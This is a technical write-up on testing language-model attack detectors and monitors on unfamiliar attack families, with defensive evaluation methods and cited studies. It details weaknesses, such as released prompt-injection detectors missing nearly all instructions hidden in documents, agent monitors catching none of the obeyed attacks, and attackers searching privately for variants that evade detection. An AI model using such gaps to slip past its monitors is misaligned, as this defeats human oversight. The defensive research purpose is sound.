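In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting to the holdout set. In theory, the number of queries it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided that the number of overfitted queries grows more slowly than the square of that size. But the constants in the proof, taken literally, require about 2.7 million independent cases to guarantee one answer to within five points with 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues got their experimental result with less cautious parameters than the proof requires.

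The guarantee also assumes that the holdout set consists of independent draws from one fixed distribution. Thresholdout could let a defender test a detector many times on the same ten families without overfitting to the particular attacks in the sample, but it would not show how well the detector works on an eleventh family.

### New attacks from known families

Whether the error is 2.3 points or 73 depends on where future attacks come from. If attackers use the same ten families in the same proportions as the sample, 2.3 points is correct, despite the correlation within families. The ten families are then the whole population, and only the attacks that each method produces vary by chance.

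A change in the proportions of attack families is also manageable. With n = 1,000, the formula gives an error of at most 7.3 points for the detection rate on any one family, for all 1,000 settings at once. The defender can then average the family rates, weighted by whatever proportions seem likely. A service whose attackers mostly download published jailbreak programs and run them unchanged may be close to this situation, where a larger sample of the same attacks does help.

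### New families

Suppose attackers use methods that are not in the sample. In the easier case, the new families come from the same source as the old ones, such as a red team that keeps inventing methods in the same way. The ten families are then a random sample of those the source produces, so the design effect applies, and only adding more families will reduce the error much.

If the source itself changes, Hoeffding's inequality no longer connects the two sets of attacks, as *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) points out. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a bound for this case. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

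ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½·D + λ

Here h is a classifier, in this case a detector with one particular setting. ε_S(h) is its error on the source domain, where the defender has labelled data, and ε_T(h) is its error on the target domain, where the defender will use it. D measures how differently pairs of classifiers from the class behave in the two domains. Each pair disagrees on some share of the inputs in each domain, and D is twice the largest difference between the source and target shares for any pair. λ is the lowest combined error on the two domains that any single classifier in the class can achieve.

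The two attacks from the worked example on smoothing constants show what D and λ measure. Suppose the source contains only long weak attacks, the target contains only short strong ones, and there is no noise. The defender considers only a = 0.1 and a = 0.5, each of which catches one type and misses the other. The two settings give opposite results on every attack in both domains, so D is zero. But neither setting catches both types, so λ is 1, and under the bound a detector that is perfect on the source can still miss every attack in the target.

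If the defender can also choose a = 0.18, which just catches both types, λ falls to zero. The settings 0.1 and 0.18 give the same result on every long attack and different results on every short one, so D is 2. The bound is again 1, and a = 0.1 still misses every short attack. A good setting now exists, but the defender cannot find it with long attacks alone, because 0.1 and 0.18 both score 100% on them.

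Ben-David and colleagues showed how to estimate D without labels by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. Their example is a spam filter adapted for a new user, whose unlabelled e-mail is available from the first day. A defender has no sample of attacks that nobody has invented yet. Even after the new attacks start, they may be only one prompt in 10,000, which would barely change a comparison of all the old traffic with all the new. The overall error is also uninformative at that rate, because a detector that never raises an alarm is wrong on only 0.01% of prompts. The bound is therefore useful only when applied to the attacks alone, and the defender would have to find those first.

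Without such a sample, the defender must assume some connection between the old attacks and the new. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that when two possible targets require different decision rules, no method that learns from the source alone can guarantee a low error on both. It describes a recent alternative, testable learning, in which the learner also receives unlabelled target data and may decline to answer. Similarly, Kaur argues that the inputs on which a model fails may be extremely rare in a red-team test's distribution but make up nearly all of the real one, so a clean test result does not limit the real failure rate unless something links the two distributions.

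Kaur also compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The prompts in the public sets resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. But most of the real queries were ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how far the public sets are from real attacks. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks that could show this.

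### Attackers who have seen the defence

All of these guarantees concern an average over a distribution of attacks, and they require that the distribution does not depend on the detector. An attacker who can study or query the detector will choose attacks that it misses, so the distribution will depend on the detector. Reusing a test set creates the opposite dependence, where the detector's setting depends on the attacks. The union bound allows for that by covering every setting at once, but it still covers only one distribution of attacks. A guarantee against an attacker who adapts to the detector would have to hold for every distribution, including one that consists of a single attack repeated forever.

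The defender therefore needs a setting s that maximises the minimum

min over x in X of r_s(x)

where r_s(x) is the probability that setting s raises an alarm on attack x, and X is the set of attacks available to the attacker. The average can be a poor guide to this minimum. Suppose a detector catches 99% of nine equally common families and 10% of a tenth. Its average detection rate is 90.1%, but an attacker who knows about the tenth family will use only that one and succeed nine times out of ten. Adding more attacks from all ten families would only measure the 90.1% more precisely.

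In that example, the sample at least included the weak family. Suppose instead that one in 100,000 of the variants an attacker could generate gets past the detector. The detection rate on random variants is then 99.999%, and a test on 10,000 of them has about a 90% chance of finding no failures. An attacker who can test variants in private needs about 100,000 random tries on average, or fewer if the detector's scores reveal which changes help. If the setting stays the same, the attacker can then reuse the successful variant indefinitely.

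The minimum over all conceivable attacks may be close to zero for any detector that lets nearly all benign traffic through, since some harmful requests look almost exactly like innocent ones. A more practical target is the minimum over attacks that someone could find with a given amount of effort. The defender can estimate this only by having people or programs search for such attacks. One success proves that the minimum is at least that low, but a failed search is harder to interpret. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each based on the response to the last, has run only one trial. To repeat the trial independently, the defender must start again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information, so the effective sample size is the number of separate campaigns.

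## How is a detector tested on attack families it was not tuned on?

A defender can test a detector on an unfamiliar kind of attack by keeping one attack family out of training and tuning, then measuring the detection rate on that family. The defender repeats the test with each family in turn, because any single family may be unusually easy or hard to detect. To choose a setting in each round, the defender keeps a second family out of training and compares settings on it, which makes this a nested leave-one-family-out test.

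### The procedure

1. Sort the attacks into families before any detector has scored them.
2. Remove near-duplicates that appear in more than one family. If several families disguise the same harmful requests, divide the requests as well, so that no request appears in both the tuning and the test attacks.
3. Divide the benign traffic into three parts: one for training, one for setting thresholds and one for the final test.
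4. Set one family, F, aside.
5. Take each remaining family G in turn and train the scorer without F or G. For each candidate smoothing constant, set the threshold that gives the permitted FPR on benign traffic, then record the detection rate on G.
6. Keep the smoothing constant with the highest average detection rate across the families G, or the one that does best on its worst G.
7. Retrain the scorer on every family except F, apply the chosen constant and set the threshold again by the same rule. Freeze this setting.
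8. Score F and the last part of the benign traffic once.
9. Return F to the pool and repeat from step 4 with the next family.

The defender then reports the detection rate for each family, the lowest of these rates, and the realised FPR, measured with the frozen setting on the benign traffic from step 8. If a detector meant to flag 1% of benign traffic actually flags 3%, part of its detection rate comes from the extra alarms.

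In step 7, the defender sets the threshold again because retraining changes the scale of the scores. A score of 0.6 from one probe may mean the same as 0.4 from the next, so the defender reuses the rule for choosing the threshold rather than its old value.

With ten families, step 5 requires a scorer for each of the 45 pairs of left-out families, and step 7 requires ten more, for a total of 55. Training that many linear probes takes little compute, but training that many large language models as detectors takes a lot. Trying more smoothing constants adds no training runs if the defender applies the smoothing only after training.

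The ten rounds produce ten slightly different detectors, and the defender will probably deploy an eleventh, trained and tuned on all the families. The results therefore measure the method of building detectors more than any one detector. If the tuned smoothing constant varies widely between rounds, it depends heavily on which families are in the pool.

### Does the second held-out family help?

In a simpler version of step 5, the defender could choose the setting on fresh attacks from the families used in training, and hold out only F. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared the two approaches for image classifiers. Domain generalisation studies classifiers that learn from some kinds of image, such as photographs, and must then classify another kind, such as cartoons. Each kind of image is called a domain, and corresponds to an attack family.

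They trained 45,900 neural networks with nine algorithms on seven datasets. For each algorithm, they tried 20 random choices of hyperparameters (values fixed before training) and selected among them in three ways. One way used the test domain, which they included for comparison but do not consider a valid test. The table gives percentage accuracy on the test domain. "Ordinary" training minimises the average error over all training examples, while IRM is designed to carry over to new domains.

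| Data used to select hyperparameters | Ordinary, all seven datasets | Ordinary, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh examples from the training domains | 67.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training domain, held out in turn | 63.8 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| The test domain | 68.9 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

Colored MNIST is a set of handwritten digits in which the link between colour and label changes from one domain to the next. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) beats ordinary training on the test domain by about 12 points when models are selected using that domain, but the advantage disappears when they are selected using fresh examples from the training domains. A researcher who had tuned on the test domain without disclosing it would have reported a large improvement that nobody could reproduce on an unseen domain.

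In the table, holding out each training domain in turn, as step 5 does, did worse on average than the simpler method. Most of the difference comes from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, ordinary training averages 69.5 with the simpler method and 68.7 with domains held out. *OoD-Bench* (2021) points out that Colored MNIST has only two training domains, so holding one out removes much of the training data. With ten attack families, step 5 still trains on eight, so the lost data matters less. With three or four families, the simpler method may well choose better settings, though Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz caution that their result does not make it the right method.

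A variant that takes less computation keeps G, the family used to choose the setting, the same in every round. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reserves a validation domain in this way. But *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning* (2024), a survey, warns that the results then depend heavily on which domain the researcher picks, which is a reason to rotate G.

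### What to hold out

"Family" has meant attacks made by the same method, but a defender can group attacks in other ways, and each grouping tests something different.

| Held out | What the test measures |
|---|---|
| Attack method | Detection of a new technique |
| Dataset | Dependence on how one group collected and formatted its data |
| Generating program or model | Dependence on traces that the generator leaves |
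| Human attacker | Detection of another person's habits and ideas |
| Period | Whether a setting tuned on past traffic still works later |

Holding out an attack method is not enough if one language model wrote all the attacks, because the tuning data still contains that model's style. The defender can check for this by testing the detector on attacks that use a held-out method and were written by a held-out model. Holding out a dataset usually changes the benign cases as well as the attacks, so a poor result may reflect a higher false positive rate rather than missed attacks.

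A test on a later period includes old and new methods in the proportions that attackers used, which makes it the closest of the five to deployment. It also exposes settings that have gone out of date. A second review titled *SoK* (2023), on detecting denial-of-service attacks with decoy servers, found little room to improve its thresholds. It warns that optimised thresholds would overfit its baseline data and suit only one point in time. But the test requires dated records of real attacks, which are scarce.

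However attacks are grouped into families, the groups should differ in what the detector can observe, because an attack with a new name may leave the same traces as an old one.

### The DARPA evaluations

The first large tests of this kind took place in 1998 and 1999, when MIT's Lincoln Laboratory evaluated intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, describes the 1998 test. The laboratory built a network that imitated the traffic of a small Air Force base and launched attacks against it. Six research groups trained and configured their systems on seven weeks of data with the attacks labelled. They then received two weeks of unlabelled data containing 120 attacks and returned lists of suspected attacks.

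The test data included 15 attack types that were not in the training data, four of them invented for the test. (The paper gives the total number of types as 38 in its abstract and 32 in its section on attacks.) At ten false alarms a day, the two best systems in each category caught on average between 63% and 93% of the old types, depending on the category. They caught fewer than 25% of the new types in two categories: denial-of-service attacks, which overload or crash a machine, and remote-to-local attacks, in which an outsider gains access to one. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, a later paper by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, puts the rate for old attacks in these two categories at roughly 80%. The three best general-purpose systems all completely missed nine of the 15 new types.

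In the other two categories, new types were no harder to detect than old ones. New programs for scanning a network used the same protocols and services as the scanners in the training data. New attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of a machine exploited different weaknesses, but many still opened the same kind of command session afterwards, and the detectors looked for that session. The organisers counted these attacks as new even though they produced activity the detectors already covered. *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (McHugh, 2000), a critique of the evaluations, objects that the organisers classified attacks purely from the attacker's point of view, which may bias an evaluation of what the defender sees.

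In one old attack, the intruder downloaded files from the victim's server. Most systems missed the test version of this attack, which used smaller files.

The poor results on new attacks led the laboratory to focus on them in 1999. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) reports on 18 systems and 58 attack types. Only one of the three weeks of training data contained attacks, and it included few of the new types. The best system in each category caught on average 72% of old, undisguised attacks and 19% of new ones, again at no more than ten false alarms a day. Every system missed ten of the types completely.

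The drop from 72% to 19% cannot all be attributed to unfamiliarity, because the new attacks may have been harder to detect anyway. Nobody tested this by training the same systems with the new types included. The samples were also small, and in 1998 two standard deviations of a detection rate came to between 12 and 18 percentage points.

The organisers also lowered each system's threshold step by step on the test data, rather than freezing it beforehand, and in 1999 they reported the best detection rate at or below ten false alarms a day. Varying the threshold made little difference in 1998 for the many systems that gave only a yes or no. But McHugh argued that presenting results this way favours systems that can be tuned to a known mix of attacks and background traffic, when the right tuning may be impossible to discover in the field. He also complained that the laboratory had not published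 evidence that its artificial traffic resembled real traffic. Lippmann and colleagues themselves warned that false-alarm rates at a working site were likely to differ.

### Separate attacks from the same generator

In *Diff-DDoS*, Hussain, Tang and colleagues (2026) froze a threshold before testing, but their tuning and test attacks came from the same generator. To detect attacks on a mobile network, their detector divides part of Milan into a grid of 81 cells. It gives each cell an attack score between 0 and 1, based on the volume of text messages, calls and internet use there over ten minutes.

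No public, labelled records of such attacks exist, so researchers simulate them. An older method multiplies traffic in the attacked cells by a fixed number, which is 169.5 for a flood of text messages. Hussain and colleagues instead used a diffusion model, a program that learns to turn random noise into realistic data. They trained it on normal traffic and multiplied its text-message volumes by 2 to 5, which made the floods much less conspicuous.

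They retrained a large neural network on attacks from the diffusion model and tested it on text-message floods. At the usual threshold of 0.5, its F1 score was 4.82%. They then used half of the 168 simulated floods to choose a better threshold, 0.05, and applied it once to the other half. F1 rose to 99.55% with a false-positive rate of 0%. With no false alarms, these F1 scores correspond to detection rates of about 2.5% and 99%. The AUROC was 1.0, so the network already ranked attacked cells above the others and only the threshold was wrong.

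This is sound evidence that 84 floods are enough to choose a threshold for 84 more of the same kind. A flood made by another program might produce scores below 0.05, and the split cannot rule that out. Every grid in the split also contained an attack, so the false positive rate was measured only on the untouched cells of attacked grids, not on wholly normal traffic.

An earlier stage of the study comes closer to testing on a held-out family, because different generators produced the training and test attacks. Networks trained on the fixed-multiplier attacks had F1 scores of at least 99.6% on further attacks of that kind. When they were tested on attacks from the diffusion model, with the threshold still at 0.5, F1 fell to zero for three of the four attack types.

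### Two reasons for missing a family

Those zeros had different causes in the two networks. On text-message floods, the smaller network had an AUROC of 0.43, which is worse than guessing, so probably no threshold would have worked well. The larger network had AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.99 across the attack types, so a lower threshold could have caught many of the attacks it missed, though not necessarily at a low FPR.

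Scorer loss is the share of a family that the detector misses even at the best setting for that family. Tuning loss is the share it misses because the defender chose the setting without the family. For a held-out family F,

tuning loss = TPR on F, tuned with F − TPR on F, tuned without F

Both terms must use the same scorer, trained without F, and the same false positive rate. If the defender retrained the scorer on F, it could learn to recognise the family, and the improvement would no longer measure only the effect of the choice of setting. The defender should tune on half of F and measure both terms on the other half, so that the first term is not inflated by testing on the attacks used for tuning.

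In the invented example from the first section, the detector caught 60% of the unfamiliar attacks, but the best setting for those attacks would have caught 70%. Tuning loss may be only part of that gap. If adding those attacks to the tuning set raised detection to 67%, the tuning loss would be 7 points. The other 3 points would be lost because the new setting is a compromise between the old attacks and the new, like the intermediate smoothing constant that barely caught both the long and the short attack.

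Fixing the FPR usually leaves little choice of threshold, so most tuning loss comes from the smoothing constant and similar choices. But when there is a wide gap between benign and attack scores, many thresholds give the same FPR. This happened with the text-message floods, where the FPR was 0% at a threshold of 0.05 and therefore also at 0.5. The 0.5 threshold was a default, not tuned on other attacks, so the 96-point difference between the two detection rates is not quite a tuning loss. Setting the threshold just above the benign scores would have caught nearly all the floods without using any attacks for tuning.

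*SDN-Assisted Network-Based Mitigation of Slow DDoS Attacks* (2018) tests detectors on three programs that tie up a web server with many slow connections. When one detector's two thresholds were tuned to one program, its balanced accuracy on that program (the average of the TPR and one minus the FPR) was as high as 0.995, but its detection rates for the other two programs were always very poor. Only the thresholds had changed, so the difference cannot be due to the scorer. However, the threshold pairs were not matched for FPR, so the results do not give a tuning loss in points.

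The 1999 evaluation showed both kinds of failure. Some systems never examined the network protocol that one attack abused, and changing their settings could not have fixed that. Slow scans went undetected because developers had set thresholds for faster ones. These misses may not all be tuning loss, because Lippmann and colleagues note that thresholds low enough to catch slow scans would also raise more false alarms. At an equal FPR, some of the slow scans might still have been missed.

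### What a clean result proves

Suppose a detector catches all ten held-out families, where "catches" means, for example, that at least 80% of a family's attacks raise an alarm. Some share p of all comparable families may still escape it. If the ten were a random sample, the chance that none of them belonged to that share is (1 − p)^10. This chance is below 5% once p exceeds

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

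So with 95% confidence, up to 26% of comparable families could still escape. The same formula gives the limit for other numbers of families.

| Held-out families, all caught | Share that could still escape (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If the detector misses one of the ten families, the bound rises to 39%. Few defenders have 59 distinct attack families, and 59 variants of ten methods do not count as 59 families.

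The formula also assumes a single frozen detector. The nested procedure tests ten detectors, each on a different family. These detectors share most of their training data, so their results are not fully independent and the bound is only approximate. To get the exact bound, a defender has to keep all ten families out of training and tuning at once, which leaves fewer families for building the detector.

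Comparisons between detectors are unreliable for the same reason. McHugh quotes Stephen Moshier, an early researcher on spotting words in recorded speech, who found that changing the test collection changed which technique performed best. The results became stable only after he greatly enlarged the collection.

The bound depends mainly on the assumption that a new attack family is comparable to those in the defender's collection. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that leaving out one domain at a time assumes that the training and test domains come from the same distribution over domains, and they describe such assumptions as untestable. A defender's collection contains the families that somebody published or that a red team thought of, so the 26% does not apply to a family that an attacker devises after studying the detector.

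## How much detection is lost on unfamiliar attacks?

In published tests, the loss on unfamiliar attacks ranges from about one percentage point to almost everything the detector could catch. Some researchers train a new scorer without the unfamiliar attacks, while others run a finished detector with a fixed threshold on new data. Few of them separate the loss due to the threshold from the loss due to the scorer. Where the results allow that separation, the scorer usually accounts for more of the loss.

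### Probes tested on datasets they had not seen

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combines 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret password. Fomin trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, and tested them in two ways. The first was cross-validation with prompts split at random, so prompts from every dataset appeared in both training and test data. The second held out one dataset at a time, trained a new probe on the rest and tested it on the held-out dataset.

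The AUROC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 when whole datasets were held out, a gap of 8.4 points. On three other language models, the gaps were 8.0, 15.4 and 16.5 points.

When AUROC falls by 8.4 points, the detection rate can fall much further. If benign and attack scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.996 corresponds to a detection rate of 92% at an FPR of 1%, and an AUROC of 0.912 corresponds to 34%. Fomin's measurements roughly fit this model. At an FPR of 3%, the model gives a detection rate of 51%, and the probes caught between 54% and 88% of held-out attacks, depending on the category. At an FPR of 0.4%, the model gives 23%, and the probes caught between 12% and 46%.

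The losses also differed greatly between datasets. The table shows results at a threshold of 0.5 for the held-out datasets that contain only attacks or only benign prompts.

| Held-out dataset | Content | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Instructions hidden in tool results | 98.9% |
| AdvBench | Direct harmful requests | 90.8% |
| Mosscap | Password extraction | 79.4% |
| LLMail | Instructions hidden in e-mails | 71.4% |
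| Yanismiraoui | Jailbreaks in several languages | 55.8% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, some with context | 42.8% |
| Enron | Benign e-mails | 17.4% |
| 10k Prompts | Benign prompts | 7.6% |
| Dolly | Benign instructions | 0.4% |

For Mosscap and Enron, Fomin also tested a probe trained on other examples from the same dataset. It caught 99.5% of the Mosscap attacks and flagged 0.8% of the Enron e-mails. Leaving the dataset out of training therefore lowered detection on Mosscap by about 20 points and raised false alarms on Enron by about 17 points, although the two tests used different samples.

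HarmBench and AdvBench both contain harmful requests, yet their detection rates differ by 48 points. When Fomin held out both at once, average accuracy on the two fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Training on either dataset had helped the probe detect attacks from the other, so holding out one dataset can still leave similar attacks in the training data. For jailbreaks and hidden instructions, holding out the whole category changed the result by only about one point.

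Changing which token the probe reads had large and opposite effects on LLMail and HarmBench attacks. Reading the last token of the user's message caught 71.4% of LLMail attacks and 42.8% of HarmBench attacks. Reading the last token of the whole formatted prompt caught 29.1% and 65.0%. A defender who tuned this choice on HarmBench would pick the second position and lose 42 percentage points of detection on LLMail. Changing the position also means retraining the probe, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the setting the way a change of threshold would. But the defender still fixes the position in advance, so the example shows how badly a choice tuned on one set of attacks can carry over to another.

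### Recognising the dataset

Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only benign prompts, so a probe can score well in cross-validation by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin showed that a linear classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the activations with 89.1% accuracy.

To look for signs that the probes relied on it, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. A probe trained on these features gives each one a weight. Fomin retrained the probe without each dataset in turn and computed

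r_j = the lowest value, over all held-out datasets i, of w_j^(−i) / w_j

Here w_j is the weight of feature j in the full probe, and w_j^(−i) is its weight when dataset i is left out. A feature with r_j near 1 keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out. Fomin called features with r_j at or below 0.5 shortcuts. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% were shortcuts on Llama and 44% on Gemma-3-27B, a larger model from Google. The share depends heavily on the cutoff. On Llama, it rose from 14% at a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

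Removing the shortcut features changed the AUROC on held-out data by only 0.1 points, so Fomin does not claim that they cause the gap. Other features may carry the same information. Seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight or training the probe to ignore a prompt's origin, changed accuracy on held-out data by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Deleting the directions in the activations that best identified the dataset gave the worst result, probably because those directions also helped to identify attacks.

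The 8.4-point gap is mostly evidence about scorers, because every held-out dataset had its own retrained probe. But the overall AUROC compares scores from different probes, so it can fall if one probe gives all its prompts higher scores than another does, even when each probe ranks its own prompts correctly. Part of the gap could therefore come from shifted scores, which a different threshold for each dataset would correct.

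Fomin also reports the best threshold for each mixed dataset, and these range from 0.01 to 0.73. With each probe unchanged, using 0.5 instead lowered F1 by 17 points on BIPIA, a set of hidden instructions, by 8 points on another dataset and by less than one point on two others. The BIPIA figure exaggerates the loss because 95% of the cases in that dataset are attacks. A detector that flagged every BIPIA input would be useless but would have an F1 of about 0.98.

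### Finished detectors with a frozen threshold

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three released prompt-injection detectors, ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2, without retraining them. Biswas set each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on 399 benign prompts, so only about four of those prompts scored above it. Biswas then ran the detectors on other data with those thresholds fixed, and also asked a general language model to judge whether each input contained an injection. Each cell below gives the miss rate and then the FPR, in percent.

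| Test data | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2, large | Prompt-Guard-2, small | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections (source of the threshold) | 54.8 / 1.0 | 53.2 / 1.0 | 83.7 / 1.0 | 31.2 / 1.0 |
| Jailbreaks | 13.6 / 1.3 | 1.0 / 16.6 | 8.3 / 19.6 | 8.1 / 8.8 |
| Hidden instructions, harmful content | 65.0 / 39.7 | 21.7 / 14.5 | 90.0 / 2.7 | 46.7 / 0.1 |
| Hidden instructions, change of task | 69.3 / 39.7 | 69.3 / 14.5 | 96.7 / 2.7 | 80.5 / 0.1 |

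The three released detectors missed more than half of the attacks even in the dataset used to set the threshold, so unfamiliarity cannot explain all of the later misses. They did much better on jailbreaks, which resemble the attacks their developers built them to catch. An attack that is new to the defender who sets the threshold can therefore still be similar to those the detector was built for.

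The measured difference between the familiar and new attacks did not predict how much detection was lost. Biswas trained a classifier to distinguish the direct injections from each of the other attack sets. It separated all of them almost perfectly, including the jailbreaks that the detectors handled well. This is a practical weakness of Ben-David and colleagues' approach of estimating D from unlabelled data, because the measured difference can be large even when no detection is lost.

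The miss rates in the last two rows look better than they should for the three released detectors, because the detectors' FPRs rose too. ProtectAI-v2 flagged 39.7% of ordinary documents and only 30.7% of documents with a hidden instruction to change the task. To correct for this, Biswas set the thresholds again on benign documents from the new data, with the same target FPR of 1%. The miss rate for these instructions rose to 99.3% for ProtectAI-v2, 96.0% for the large version of Prompt-Guard-2 and 100% for the small version.

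At an FPR of 1%, ProtectAI-v2 caught 45.2% of direct injections and 0.7% of hidden ones. The large Prompt-Guard-2 caught 46.8% and 4.0%, respectively. These losses come from how the detectors score inputs, since each detector had only one threshold to set and no threshold at that FPR would have caught more.

Biswas instead attributes the judge's failure to its threshold. The judge missed 80.5% of the hidden instructions to change the task, but its AUROC on them was 0.909 and its FPR had fallen from 1% to 0.1%. A lower threshold would probably have caught more of the attacks, but it is unclear how many more because Biswas does not report the judge's miss rate at a reset threshold. The high AUROC is weak evidence here, since Tehabsim and colleagues found that a detector can have a high AUROC and still have a low detection rate at a strict threshold.

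The benign data used to set the threshold also had a large effect. Biswas set four thresholds for ProtectAI-v2, each on a different benign collection, and applied them to the same direct injections. The miss rates were 54.8%, 55.9%, 82.5% and 95.4%. The highest came from a collection of harmless prompts containing words typical of injections, which raised the 99th percentile. Only the threshold changed between these tests, but the four thresholds also have different FPRs on ordinary prompts.

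### Why the missed attacks looked safe

The released detectors scored the attacks they missed as almost certainly benign, with average scores of roughly 0.001 to 0.007 on a scale where 1 means a certain attack. Biswas reports the average of one minus the score over all misses, which was at least 0.99 for every detector and dataset with enough misses to measure. The low thresholds guarantee part of that result, because a miss below a threshold of 0.004 must count as at least 0.996. But the scores were well below the thresholds, so sending borderline cases to a second check would have recovered few of the missed attacks.

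Expected calibration error, a common measure of whether scores are correct as probabilities, did not reveal the problem. It groups inputs by score and compares each group's average score with its actual share of attacks. On hidden instructions with harmful content, the large Prompt-Guard-2 had an error of 0.062, which looks good, but its error on the attacks alone was 0.907. Only 60 of the 838 inputs were attacks, so a detector that scored every input zero would have had an overall error of just 0.072.

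Biswas then tested what the detectors respond to. ProtectAI-v2 gave harmlessly worded instructions an average score of 0.523 on their own and 0.070 inside a document. Added length did not explain the drop, since the score was 0.600 with 600 characters of meaningless padding around the instruction and 0.007 with 600 characters of coherent text. Prompt-Guard-2 scored these instructions near zero with or without a document because it responded mainly to harmful wording, which they lacked, and changing a detector's threshold cannot make up for information missing from its scores.

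The hidden instructions all came from BIPIA, and Biswas placed each one at the end of its document. The near-total loss may therefore be specific to this kind of injection.

### Unfamiliar benign traffic

A threshold can also fail because the benign inputs change. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) froze prompt-injection detectors and their thresholds and tested them on several kinds of new data. One detector had an F1 above 0.98 on held-out data from the original distribution but flagged about a third of a set of harmless prompts from public collections. The set covered only topics close to security, so this result does not estimate the false positive rate in ordinary use.

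They trained three detectors themselves and chose each threshold to maximise F1 on validation data. For one of them, a fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3 language model, the threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across five training runs that differed only in random seed. A likely explanation is that the validation data were too easy. If nearly all benign scores are close to 0 and nearly all attack scores are close to 1, almost any threshold between them gives the same F1, and the choice among them is down to chance. New inputs with scores in the middle would then be flagged in some runs and not in others.

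A better threshold would not have solved the problem. Shire and Kim tried every threshold and found none that kept F1 at 0.95 or more while flagging at most 10% of the public benign prompts. The lowest false positive rates that met the F1 requirement were 22.6%, 24.1% and 27.7% for the three detectors. Training the detectors on additional harmless prompts that resemble attacks nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts written in the same way, but left many on the public ones. The detectors had overfitted to the added examples, much as a setting can overfit to simulated attacks.

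New subject matter affected the detectors differently. DistilBERT, a smaller language model, caught only 43.5% of attacks in computer code, though it caught nearly all attacks elsewhere. The simplest detector, based on word frequencies, caught as many attacks as before in legal text but flagged 25.2% of the benign cases. The scorer and threshold were both frozen, so these two results combine scorer loss and tuning loss.

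*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) examined a similar problem for monitors of language-model agents. It used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent encounters hidden instructions while using tools. A probe read the agent's activations and predicted whether the agent would carry out the attacker's goal. The agent attempted each case ten times. Gao fixed the thresholds before the test and counted a false alarm if any safe attempt in a case raised an alarm.

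The monitor's AUROC was 0.922, but at the threshold meant for an FPR of 5% it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent had obeyed the attacker. Gao's two primary monitors, one that read activations and one that also used visible text, had FPRs of 18.7% and 20.0% at thresholds meant for 10%. Raising the thresholds to correct this could only lower detection. The AUROC was calculated over individual attempts, but alarms were counted per case, so a safe case with ten attempts had ten chances to raise an alarm. Long inputs produce extra false alarms for the same reason.

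Gao labelled the test insufficient because it had only 38 positive cases, fewer than the minimum of 40 set in advance. If the cases are independent, catching none of them is still strong evidence that the true detection rate was below 8%. The result does not show a loss relative to familiar attacks, because there is no matching detection rate for those attacks. The FPRs of the two primary monitors do show how far a locked threshold can miss its target.

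On another benchmark, Gao set no threshold because there were only 23 independent safe cases. The bound for held-out families also applies to safe cases. Even if the threshold is the highest score among them, 95% confidence that the FPR is at most 10% requires 29 safe cases, and at most 5% requires 59. On two further benchmarks, the monitor with the lower AUROC caught a larger share of positive cases at the locked 5% threshold. It caught 71.9% with an AUROC of 0.935, while the other caught 64.2% with an AUROC of 0.957.

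### A threshold that transferred

*HalluProbe* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller losses in detection for backdoors in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. An attacker plants a backdoor by adding altered examples to a model's training data. The model then behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in a picture. The paper introduces a detector that inspects a whole model to decide whether it has a backdoor.

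The detector has the model describe each of 100 ordinary images twice, once with a decoding method that encourages hallucinations (words unsupported by the image) and once with a method that suppresses them. It collects the words that appear only in the first description. In a clean model these words vary, but in a backdoored model the attacker's target word tends to recur. For example, a model trained to turn "person" into "dog" describes a dog on skis. The score is the difference between the shares of the two most common collected words.

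Guo and colleagues set the threshold once, at 0.023, using one vision-language model and one attack, BadNet. They then tested six attacks on three models, with 24 backdoored and 24 clean copies for each combination. Accuracy ranged from 87.5% to 97.9%.

They also calibrated the threshold on each of the six attacks in turn and applied it to all six, on one of the models. Only the threshold could be fitted to an attack, because the scorer has no weights to train. A threshold calibrated on a different attack lowered accuracy by one percentage point on average, compared with one calibrated on the target attack. The largest drop was 4.2 points, or two of the 48 copies in each test.

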